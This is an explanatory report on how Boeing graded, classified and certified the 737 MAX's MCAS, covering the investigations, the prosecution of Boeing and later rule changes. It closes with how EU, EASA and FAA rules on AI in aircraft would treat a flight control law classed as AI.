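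Boeing assessed the effects of an MCAS failure separately from its causes. An engineer might reasonably do this, since a hazard assessment deals with effects and a fault tree deals with causes, but in this case the cause changed the effect. Pilots can more easily recognize that the stabilizer is moving when the cockpit is quiet than when the column is shaking and the instruments disagree, even if it moves by the same amount.

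Boeing also traced single and multiple failures through the whole airplane, in an analysis that should have dealt with combined effects. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing examined only the case it considered worst, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives a false reading. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that Boeing already considered this combination catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS.

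A false reading from one sensor seemed less severe than the worst case, but it was far more likely. If each sensor has a one in 200,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both fail in the same hour about once in 40 billion hours. The analysis focused on both sensors failing together and did not account for MCAS having made a single failure much more dangerous.

The blog satcom.guru argues that the alarms alone probably deserved a hazardous grade, and that MCAS made the combination catastrophic. By the blog's own count, Boeing airplanes had 30 false high angle-of-attack readings over 18 years without a significant incident before MCAS. That record casts some doubt on the hazardous grade for the alarms alone. It also strengthens the claim about MCAS, because it suggests that crews could usually cope with the alarms when nothing was also moving the stabilizer.

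Boeing's internal instructions for safe design called for removing a hazard, or adding protective features or warnings, before relying on pilots. The panel found that Boeing had relied mainly on pilot action for MCAS, contrary to those instructions. The panel wanted the FAA to reexamine every major hazard for which crew action is a key protection, in case some could be catastrophic.

### What the investigators disagreed about

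Investigators from Indonesia, Ethiopia, the United States and France have commented on how the crews performed. According to Indonesia's final report, factors in the Lion Air crash included the crew's weaknesses and Boeing's assumptions about pilots, which followed industry guidelines but turned out to be incorrect.

Ethiopia's investigators gave MCAS's commands as the probable cause of the second crash, and placed most of the remaining responsibility on the system's design and the training Boeing had provided. The NTSB agreed about the role of MCAS but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of engine thrust. It also criticized the airline for not preparing its pilots well enough after the Lion Air crash. The BEA found that, before MCAS first acted, the crew had not carried out the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed,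 and had coordinated poorly.

The flight data partly support these criticisms. But a severity grade is a prediction about every crew likely to fly the airplane, so crew mistakes do not show that the grade was right. The NTSB had written in 2019 that industry experts generally want aircraft systems designed to limit the consequences of human error. Its two positions are compatible, because the crew could have done better and Boeing could still have been wrong to rely on their doing so.

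Boeing also assumed too narrow a range of experience among those crews. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the company expected MAX pilots to have flown the 737 NG first, but the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX. US airlines require co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience before hiring them. Many other countries have no such requirement, so an airplane sold worldwide has to be safe with less experienced pilots too.

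### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

On November 5, 2018, a week after the Lion Air crash, the FAA made a preliminary risk assessment and decided it had to act urgently. In December, it produced a fuller estimate with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a procedure for forecasting how many accidents a known defect will cause. A U.S. House committee published the result a year later. If the software was not changed, the FAA expected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds.

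If 4,800 airplanes each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 432 million hours, and 15 crashes would mean one every 29 million hours. That estimated rate is about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, which is one per billion hours. Boeing had graded the failure as major, a class that does not allow for any fatal crashes.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it regarded its emergency directive to pilots as an interim measure until Boeing changed the software. The estimated risk over a short period looks modest, since at the rate above a fleet of 300 airplanes would have a crash about once in 32 years. The second crash came a little over four months after the first. A single crash cannot disprove the estimate, but it suggests that the FAA had overestimated the crews or underestimated how often a sensor would fail.

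An earlier case had shown that instructions to pilots may not work. After a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways crashed in 2005, the FAA ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude warning sounded. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an FAA inspector was later aboard a major US airline's flight when the warning went off, and the pilots did not put on their masks. The FAA eventually required crews to review the procedure before their first flight of the day.

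The panel suggested that the FAA consider similar briefings when it relies on a procedure after a fatal accident. It also recommended accepting much less risk while a permanent fix is on the way, for example 10 to 25 percent of the usual limit.

### New grades for the redesign

For the redesigned MAX, the FAA stopped accepting a quick response from the pilots as a safeguard. Boeing prepared a single safety assessment that covered MCAS, the rest of the speed trim system and everything connected to them. The FAA concluded from this assessment and simulator tests that no failure of the speed trim system required immediate action or exceptional skill from the pilots. It also found no remaining single failure of the system that could be catastrophic.

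The most important regrading was of rare faults inside a flight control computer that could cause a runaway stabilizer. The FAA's advisory board reports that Boeing regraded two such faults, in the processor and the memory, as catastrophic after simulator tests. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rare it is, so the two computers now check each other's trim commands. In the fault tree example above, the computer also becomes the main remaining risk once the control law compares two sensors.

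The safety assessment also raised the required assurance level. The supplier, Collins Aerospace, developed the new software to level A objectives under an earlier edition of DO-178C. Auditors from the FAA, EASA and Canada's regulator reviewed the work in four stages, and the company had to resolve the findings from each stage before the next audit.

The advisory board also found problems in the safety analysis. Boeing's draft fault trees for MCAS contained inconsistent probabilities, and the fault tree for a runaway stabilizer at low altitude revealed a design error in a monitor. Boeing corrected the fault trees and explained how the error had occurred. It also had to show that it had considered combined failures of the trim system and the spoilers, which the main assessment had not formally covered.

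The FAA no longer allows airlines to carry passengers on a MAX when the speed trim function or one of the two flight control computers is not working. It used to allow this, which was consistent with Boeing's view that losing MCAS was minor.

This time the simulator tests included the other alarms. Four airline crews each flew at least four of seven scenarios without being told what to do, according to the FAA. In one, a vane broke off during takeoff, and in another, a vane's reading was wrong by 40 degrees. The tests were far more realistic than the original ones, but there were still too few to measure how often crews make mistakes. Even 16 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of one in six. The redesign is therefore safer mainly because it no longer depends on crews responding quickly and correctly.

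The FAA kept the "major" grade for a false stick shaker warning, based on simulator tests and similar failures in the 737 NG. Its advisory board found no objective evidence for a higher grade. If the FAA had graded the false warning as "hazardous", Boeing would have had to provide a way to silence it.

Some foreign regulators still wanted pilots to be able to silence the stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. FAA pilots tried this in 42 simulator runs, and all the participants agreed that it might not fit the intent of the rules on where cockpit controls should be. The FAA accordingly certified the 2020 redesign without a way to silence the stick shaker, and Boeing added a switch for that with the MAX 10.

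## How MCAS escaped scrutiny as a new function

Regulators look most closely at the new parts of a design. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to a system the 737 already had, and the FAA never examined it as a new function. The dispute over that choice is about whether to judge a function's newness by its software, the surface it moves, or the purpose of moving it.

### The Changed Product Rule

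When a manufacturer changes an approved airplane, the Changed Product Rule (14 CFR 21.101) determines which safety rules the new version must meet. If the change is "substantial", the manufacturer needs a new type certificate and the whole airplane must meet current rules. A lesser change needs only an amended certificate, and current rules apply only to the changed areas and the areas they affect. The manufacturer may use an older version of a rule even for those areas if the change is not significant, or if the current version would add little safety or be impractical.

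Boeing had strong commercial reasons to change the 737 rather than replace it. One analyst estimated in 2011 that a new airplane would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified for an amended certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency and Boeing had followed the rules in reaching that decision, but the panel criticized the rules themselves. FAA guidance on what makes a change substantial covers large structural changes but not new software or changes in the pilots' role. Key words such as "substantial" and "affect" have no clear definition, and FAA officials gave the panel differing opinions on how to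 apply the rule.

The MAX's certificate listed exceptions to about 40 regulations. Boeing's main justifications for exceptions were the MAX's similarity to the 737 NG and the risk that differences between the two would confuse pilots. Confusion is a reasonable concern for pilots who fly both, but it also gives a manufacturer a reason to keep every difference small, or at least to document it as small.

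Another current rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, requires that a trained crew be able to safely use each piece of cockpit equipment, both on its own and with other equipment. Boeing did not identify MCAS as covered by the rule, presumably because pilots did not operate it. Nobody designed tests of how people would cope with MCAS.

### Why the old sensors drew no fresh review

The MAX kept the 737 NG's angle-of-attack sensors unchanged. MCAS did not affect them, because information flowed only from the sensors to MCAS. The sensors were therefore neither a changed area nor an affected one under the rule.

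But MCAS changed what a false reading could do. Suppose a homeowner connects a new sprinkler system to an old smoke detector. The detector works as before, but a false alarm from burnt toast, which used to cause only noise, now sets off the sprinklers and floods the kitchen. An inspector who looks only at the sprinklers and the parts they affect could miss this.

The panel recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors. It noted that the rule's drafters had intended something close to this, with manufacturers treating the whole airplane as affected until they had shown otherwise. Boeing instead showed compliance one change and one regulation at a time.

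### The case for and against novelty

Boeing argued that MCAS was not new because it belonged to the speed trim system, which had long moved the 737's stabilizer automatically while the pilot flew by hand. The company also argued that it had already put a version of MCAS on the KC-46, a US Air Force refueling tanker derived from the 767 airliner. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as "new or novel", partly because of the tanker.

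MCAS's software was part of the older speed trim system, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts. But MCAS was still a new function, because it trimmed faster than the speed trim system and kept trimming while the pilot pulled back on the control column.

The tanker is a weak precedent, because its version had protections that the MAX's original version lacked.

| | KC-46 tanker | Original 737 MAX |
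|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One |
| Commands | One per activation | Repeated commands possible |
| Nose-down authority | Limited, so easier to counteract | Up to 2.5° per command, with no overall limit |
| Effect of pulling back on the control column | Stops MCAS | Does not stop MCAS |

Unlike the MAX's version of MCAS, the tanker's checked more than one sensor and yielded when the pilot pulled back on the controls, so any evidence of safety from the tanker applied only to that design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought these differences in function and implementation were a reason to present the MAX's version to the FAA as new.

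The panel's main argument was that MCAS used the stabilizer in a way the regulations had not anticipated, to make the column feel heavier rather than to trim the airplane. The panel believed that FAA specialists would probably have called for an issue paper if they had known the details. An issue paper is a document in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle how a design will meet the rules when the answer is not obvious. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 of them for the MAX, including four on flight control systems, but none specifically on MCAS.

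The panel thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. Nobody can test that claim now, but it is plausible, because anyone asked to justify using the larger stabilizer to adjust the feel of the smaller elevator would have had to compare their strength.

### The 2013 notes

In 2013, Boeing employees discussed what would happen if they called MCAS new. A May 21 entry in a company database described the problem as cost, because every new "buzzword" meant changes to manuals and training for Boeing and the airlines. It proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and describing the function as "revised speed trim".

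According to a June 7 email summarizing the outcome, if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee authorized to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed. The group also planned to make its presentation to EASA consistent with that description.

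Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in 2020 that it had hidden nothing. It said its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had explicitly called it new. It also pointed out that the 2013 group had recommended keeping the name. The committee agreed that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new.

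The notes are therefore good evidence of why Boeing preferred one description of MCAS to another, though they do little to show that it concealed the system's existence. According to the notes, nobody argued that calling MCAS an addition would help a regulator or pilot understand it. The committee found no senior managers at the meeting, so the notes alone do not show that senior management set a policy.

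Senior managers did share the concern about training. The FAA grades the training pilots need to move between related airplanes on a scale from Level A, which can be as little as reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the airplane itself. Level B allows lectures or a computer course followed by a test. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than 16 hours of Level B training for the MAX. In May 2013 the program's chief engineer listed a side effect of MCAS on the autopilot as one of the risks to that goal.

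The FAA later asked whether many small differences between the two airplanes might together require more than Level B. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing replied that earlier programs offered no precedent for adding up such differences and that FAA guidance did not require it. The agency accepted this answer in January 2016.

Treating MCAS as part of speed trim also eliminated a planned warning light. A November 2012 design memo included a light to tell pilots that MCAS had failed to activate, but Boeing later dropped it, explaining that the existing SPEED TRIM FAIL light covered the same failure. According to notes of a 2014 meeting, losing MCAS was a minor failure if a light alerted pilots to it and a major one otherwise. By using the existing light, Boeing could keep the minor rating without putting the name MCAS in the cockpit.

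### Was MCAS a stall identification system?

Expanding MCAS to low speeds raised a different classification problem. FAA rules require that a pilot be able to recognize a stall, and one accepted sign is a nose drop that the pilot cannot readily stop. Airplanes that don't do this naturally need a device, such as a stick pusher, to produce an unmistakable sign. Engineers call such a device a stall identification system. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to trigger one by mistake.

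The MAX's nose dropped in Boeing's stall tests with the flaps and landing gear up. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suspected that the airplane's automatic systems largely caused this, probably through MCAS moving the stabilizer. It was hard to tell because the test pilots stopped moving the column when elevator feel shift came on, a system that makes the column harder to pull near a stall. The data might therefore not show whether a harder pull would have stopped the nose from dropping.

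The answer depends on how the airplane stalls without any of these aids. If its nose would drop clearly enough to meet the rules, MCAS only improved its handling, but if not, MCAS and the related systems were supplying the sign of a stall that the rules require. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because it found the airplane's stall behavior unacceptable with the speed trim system alone, which gives some support to the second possibility. The panel could not rule that possibility out, and it asked the FAA to examine how the airplane stalls without the aids.

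If the FAA had classed MCAS as a stall identification system, the original design would not have met the guidance, because one bad sensor could trigger MCAS. Boeing would have needed a second sensor or some other safeguard, even if every severity grade had stayed the same. The 2020 redesign made the classification much less important, because MCAS now compares both sensors.

### Safety analysis stopped at Revision C

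Boeing recorded the requirements for MCAS in a series of revisions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review compared these revisions with the safety analyses, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported their dates.

| Revision | Date | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| B | July 8, 2015 | The first to record a slow reaction by a test pilot |
| C | October 19, 2015 | High-speed values only; the last version with a documented safety analysis |
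| D | March 30, 2016 | Added low-speed values and larger stabilizer movements |
| E | July 5, 2016 | The version the FAA certified in March 2017 |
| F | December 20, 2017 | Issued after certification |
| G | June 11, 2018 | Issued after certification, four months before the Lion Air crash |

The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. The certified version came two revisions later. The low-speed function that acted on the accident flights was added after Revision C, so the documented analysis did not cover it.

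Boeing did not update the analysis because it considered high speed the critical case. The force of the air on the stabilizer grows with the square of the airspeed, so one degree of movement has more effect at high speed than at low speed. But the stabilizer stays where MCAS leaves it while the airplane accelerates, so a false activation at low speed could become a high-speed problem within a minute or two. If the speed rises from 250 to 340 knots, the force grows by a factor of (340/250)² = 1.85, and a movement of 2.5 degrees has roughly the effect that 4.6 degrees would have had at 250 knots.

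Some Boeing employees raised the right concerns between revisions. In December 2015, an engineer authorized to act for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against the pilot's trim commands. An engineer asked what would happen with a faulty angle-of-attack reading, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. But it would not do so if the airplane's computers accepted the false reading as valid. Another colleague wrote in an email that he or she did not consider the problem a safety issue, but acknowledged that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up badly out of trim. Participants in a June 22 meeting concluded that MCAS did not need to be redesigned for faulty readings.

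Boeing also had a warning from its simulator in November 2012, when two of its pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a tight turn. One dealt with it in about four seconds, with help from the other crew member. The second pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should classify the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that not all pilots would recognize it quickly enough.

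The finding appeared in all six revisions from B to G. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA worked on or received those documents, but Boeing could find no record that anyone had shared them with the agency. The slow response cast doubt on the assumed reaction time of four seconds, although one response in an extreme maneuver does not show how airline pilots would perform in normal flight. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

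The chief engineer who approved MCAS told the committee's staff that he had not known about the ten-second result. He also had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, the FAA may authorize a manufacturer's employees to check designs and approve documents on its behalf. Aviation authorities around the world delegate work in similar ways because they cannot employ enough specialists for every project. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit under the program. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programs.

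At first, the FAA delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, or 87 percent.

The FAA had meant to retain approval of the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS, but it delegated both approvals to Boeing's unit. Boeing submitted the stabilizer analysis in November 2016, and the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval in December. In January 2017, the FAA rejected a version of the flight control computer analysis that needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the airplane two months later.

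The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But FAA specialists could not have learned the essentials of MCAS from the documents Boeing submitted, which scattered the description among several files. The certification plans did not mention MCAS's expansion to low speeds. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. These employees had to try to resolve technical problems within their own unit before taking them to the agency's engineers.

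Keeping a decision within the FAA does not guarantee a cautious outcome either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a dispute over the MAX's rudder cable, which debris from a broken engine could damage. FAA managers accepted the design against the advice of at least 18 of the agency's officials, 13 of them technical experts.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA office overseeing Boeing drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. The draft found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violations of the rules. The committee took this as a sign that the rules were inadequate. This conclusion is fair because manufacturers have little legal reason to explain a powerful flight control function if they can comply without doing so.

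### Removal from the manuals

An early draft of the MAX's pilot operating manual described MCAS. Boeing also told at least one customer, Southwest Airlines, about the system. A July 2014 presentation to the airline included two slides on MCAS's purpose and when it would operate, but the airline's pilots did not receive this information.

On the morning of March 30, 2016, Boeing's program leaders approved expanding MCAS to low speeds. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official to ask if Boeing could remove MCAS from the operating manual and training material. The pilot wrote that MCAS operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the expansion, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. Either way, the FAA based its decision on an outdated description.

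The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that no formal process required engineers, training specialists and human factors experts to agree on the removal. The FAA board that set training requirements therefore did not fully understand MCAS. The panel also found that FAA guidance let Boeing put most operating procedures in a separate manual that the agency did not approve, although they are supposed to be in the flight manual, which regulations require the FAA to approve.

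Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the airplane without burdening them with details of its systems. Manuals have to leave things out, but a pilot who has never heard of MCAS could mistake its movements for those of the speed trim system, as Indonesia's investigators pointed out, and the two called for different responses.

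Even after the Lion Air crash, neither Boeing's first bulletin to pilots nor the FAA's emergency directive mentioned MCAS. Boeing described it in a message to airlines on November 10, 2018, twelve days after the crash. In January 2019 the company was still telling the FAA that it had valid reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. It changed its position after the second crash.

### The prosecution of Boeing

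In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The charge did not address whether the design was safe. The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct.

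The former chief technical pilot was the only individual to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. The acquittal did not affect Boeing's agreement, but it meant that no jury had accepted the government's account of deliberate deception.

Families of the people who died objected that the Justice Department had negotiated the agreement without consulting them. In October 2022 a federal court in Texas recognized relatives as representatives of crime victims, and in January 2023 Boeing pleaded not guilty at a hearing, according to the department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. The court held that the department had violated the families' right to be consulted but left the agreement in place.

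In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures. The new agreement also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, though the families might have expected an independent monitor.

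O'Connor dismissed the case on November 6, 2025. The judge said he had no authority to reject the government's decision, but wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

The families lost their appeal on March 31, 2026. The Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the department had adequately consulted them about the new agreement, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. The court declined to rehear the case in May, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). The department can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the agreement.

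The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That explanation matches the fraud charge, which was about information, but the accident investigators' findings were much broader, covering the sensor, the control law and the crews. Because the case ended without a trial of the company, no court has ruled on whether Boeing should have presented MCAS as a new function.

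### Changes to the rules

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. The duty depends on what the system does, so Boeing would have had to disclose how MCAS worked even if it had described MCAS as an extension of an older system.

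The act also tightened the rules for delegating certification work to manufacturers. The FAA now approves each employee who joins a manufacturer's certification unit, and the company may not legally interfere with their work. Before delegating certain findings on critical design features, the agency must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. This requirement applies to novel or unusual features, so it still depends on the classification that caused trouble with MCAS.

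The FAA's rewrite of its system safety rule took effect in September 2024. It applies to new applications, so it did not require Boeing to reassess airplanes the agency had already approved. Its effect on future versions of old designs depends partly on the Changed Product Rule, under which a manufacturer that qualifies for an exception can ask to use an earlier version of a regulation.

The act left the Changed Product Rule in place and directed the FAA to work with foreign authorities on improving it, because regulators keep their versions similar so that a manufacturer does not face a different test in each country. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked for a review of every change at the level of the whole airplane, and for criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards.

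The act requires more scrutiny of manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots respond, but it does not replace the FAA's standard reaction times. The panel wanted manufacturers to justify a reaction time for each failure that accounted for surprise and every alarm that would sound with the failure. Test pilots would then wait that long before responding, even if they recognized the failure at once.

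## What would change if a flight control law were classed as AI

When the FAA certified the MAX in 2017, classing MCAS as AI would have had no legal effect, because neither the United States nor the European Union had rules for AI in aircraft. Both are now developing them. A manufacturer that described a new flight control law as AI today would face more questions from regulators, but fewer new legal duties than one might expect from the EU's AI Act.

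### How the AI Act treats aircraft

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs approval from an independent body. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition of a safety component, which is a part that either has a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. MCAS would meet this definition because its failure could endanger people, even if Boeing argued that it only adjusted the feel of the control column and had no safety function.

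The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet rules on risk management, data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Whether these rules apply directly to a product depends on which section of Annex I lists the EU law that covers it. Section A covers products such as elevators and medical devices, whose makers must meet the rules directly. Section B covers cars, trains, ships and aviation, where regulators already approve products under their own detailed rules. Under Article 2(2), hardly any of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in Section B products.

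In the 2024 text, the main aviation entry in Section B refers specifically to drones and the equipment that controls them, so an airliner's flight controls may not be on the list. The outcome for an airliner is much the same either way, because Article 108 amends the EU's main civil aviation law. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes airworthiness rules about AI safety components. Boeing or Airbus would notice a difference only once the Commission or EASA had turned those requirements into aviation rules.

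The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this arrangement. It also added the same "take into account" paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation law, according to an independent website's page on the changes, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. EU lawmakers called this a technical correction. The seven articles cover other subjects, such as aircrew and aerodromes, and the airworthiness articles that govern a flight control law already had the paragraph.

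The Omnibus also added a new Article 60a to the short list of provisions that apply to Section B products. The European Commission explained in its original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that it wanted to allow real-world testing of high-risk AI in such products. A test airplane would presumably still need permission to fly under aviation law.

The Omnibus changed the rules for machinery more than those for aviation. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into machinery law, with the new rules applying by August 2028. For aviation, the Commission only has to consider those requirements, so it and EASA can decide how much of the AI Act applies to cockpit systems.

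### EASA's proposed rules

EASA is preparing its AI rules in two stages. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, detailed specifications that it presents as its response to the Act's high-risk requirements. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which are Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

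EASA has no finished AI regulation to apply to a flight control law. In the meantime, it has used special conditions to apply its AI guidance to individual certification projects, according to its 2023 roadmap.

The November proposal focuses on AI that learns from data, so a hand-written control law would fit it poorly even if it were classed as AI. EASA's June 2026 concept paper also covers symbolic AI and Level 3 systems.

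In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) summarizes what it wants from applicants. A manufacturer would declare the conditions in which its system is meant to work and provide evidence that it is safe in them. The manufacturer would also control the quality of its training data, explain the system's limits to users and monitor its performance after approval. EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough"; the manufacturer would also have to give people a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and means of override.

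The amount of evidence EASA requires depends on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. A manufacturer that underestimates the risk could therefore satisfy the agency with too little evidence.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's policy is to apply existing safety rules to AI except where they prove inadequate. Those rules require a designer to show that a system does its job and that its failures are acceptable. The FAA expects the rules to be adequate for learned AI, but accepts that engineers need new ways to show compliance. It also holds the designer responsible for whatever the system does, so calling MCAS AI would not have moved any responsibility from Boeing to the software.

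The FAA treats trouble between pilots and automation as an AI problem only if AI adds a new risk. The confusion over MCAS would not count as one, since other automation can surprise pilots in the same way. A neural network that trimmed the stabilizer might add a new risk, because it may be impossible to put the network's rule into words, whereas Boeing could have told pilots the rule MCAS followed.

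Classing a flight control law as AI would still change how the FAA handles the project. In 2024 the FAA planned a policy statement asking manufacturers to disclose any use of AI early, and it intended to be directly involved in these projects because they are novel or unusual. The agency and the manufacturer would settle the details in issue papers. MCAS had no issue paper of its own, and the FAA delegated approval of the main safety analyses to Boeing employees.

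Classing a flight control law as AI could also mean a long wait for approval. The FAA wants to gain experience with functions whose failure would be minor before it approves more critical ones, so a learned control law for an airliner would be among the last it approved. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

The 2024 timetable called for a draft policy statement and memo by the end of that year and papers on particular uses of AI in early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars, the documents in which the FAA sets out accepted ways to comply. Since then, the work has largely gone project by project. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on an industry panel at which Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace described taking the company's first machine-learning component, which calculates the best cruising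 altitude, through the FAA. The company worked with the agency for over a year on a function that offered nothing new, because the aim was to try out the approval process. The component carries much less risk than a network that moves the tail, since a poor cruising altitude mostly wastes fuel.

### Where the usual checks fail

If Boeing had trained a neural network on thousands of simulated maneuvers to do MCAS's job, engineers could still have required the control column to get harder to pull near a stall. But they could not have traced the network's weights back to that requirement. In the FAA's view, the learned algorithm itself replaces the detailed requirements. Engineers could have proved that the computer applied the trained weights correctly without knowing whether those weights produced the required behavior.

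The software tests in DO-178C would not reveal much about a neural network either, because they measure how thoroughly engineers have exercised the code. A network does much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run nearly all of its code. MCAS's code, by contrast, has separate branches for flaps up and flaps down, and a tester can see when one has not been tested.

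Failure analysis has a similar gap. Engineers normally list how each part of a system can fail and work out the effects. For MCAS, one entry would be a vane that reads too high. A network can behave oddly when no part has failed, for example by trimming correctly at 14 and 16 degrees and wrongly at 15. The FAA warns that engineers may not be able to identify such behavior in advance. It suggests heavy stress testing of the component, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

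An older document, the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, identifies two more problems. Existing practice calls for comprehensive tests over the typical range of inputs, which is hard when the number of possible inputs is enormous. Existing practice also has no rules for the data used to train and test a network. The plan also lists a lack of repeatable results as an obstacle, but developers can avoid that by freezing the network.

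A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been writing a standard to fill these gaps, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It covers models that developers train and freeze before use. It adds steps for managing the data and for designing and checking the model, and leaves the remaining software and hardware to existing standards. In 2024 the FAA listed the standard's date as "TBD". A July 2026 report sponsored by the agency still described existing standards as possibly inadequate for machine learning.

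Engineers can also limit what a network can do without explaining how it works. In runtime assurance, which the FAA is studying, a simpler program monitors the network's output and blocks it or switches to a backup if the output exceeds a set limit. The redesigned MCAS has an overall limit of this type, which would also work on a version of MCAS learned from data.

The FAA asks why anyone would keep such a backup in reserve if it can guarantee safety. One answer is that it may be safe but not good enough for everyday use. For MCAS, the simplest backup is to do nothing, which rules out a runaway, but the airplane then fails the handling rules that led Boeing to add MCAS.

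### Overarching Properties

The report from July 2026 proposes a different kind of evidence. DO-178C has developers complete a set of prescribed activities. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, instead have them argue that the finished product has three "Overarching Properties":

- Intent: the behavior that the developers have defined is correct and complete, judged by what the people who need the system want.
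- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the defined behavior does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA and NASA are considering this approach as an alternative for software that existing standards do not suit, but the report is not FAA policy.

Its example is a hypothetical system that keeps an airplane on the runway's center line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a separate neural network, which estimates how far the airplane is from the center line and which way it is pointing. A flight management computer combines the estimates, and the autopilot steers. Wrong steering could be catastrophic, so the researchers assume the system needs level A assurance.

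The network is tiny, with roughly 2,300 learned numbers. Its input is a picture of 8 by 16 gray squares. Even if each square could have only 256 shades, there would be 256¹²⁸ possible pictures, or about a 2 followed by 308 zeros. Nobody can test them all, so a great deal depends on which pictures the network learned from.

The pictures came from a flight simulator. A network trained only on morning pictures had an error score of 2.3 on other morning pictures and 103 on night ones. Another network, trained on pictures from all conditions, scored 15.7 at night and 2.7 to 3.7 at other times. So the training data partly fills the role of written requirements in ordinary software. Paul and colleagues therefore require the data to include every known variation, apart from deliberate attacks, that could affect the network's output in foreseeable conditions.

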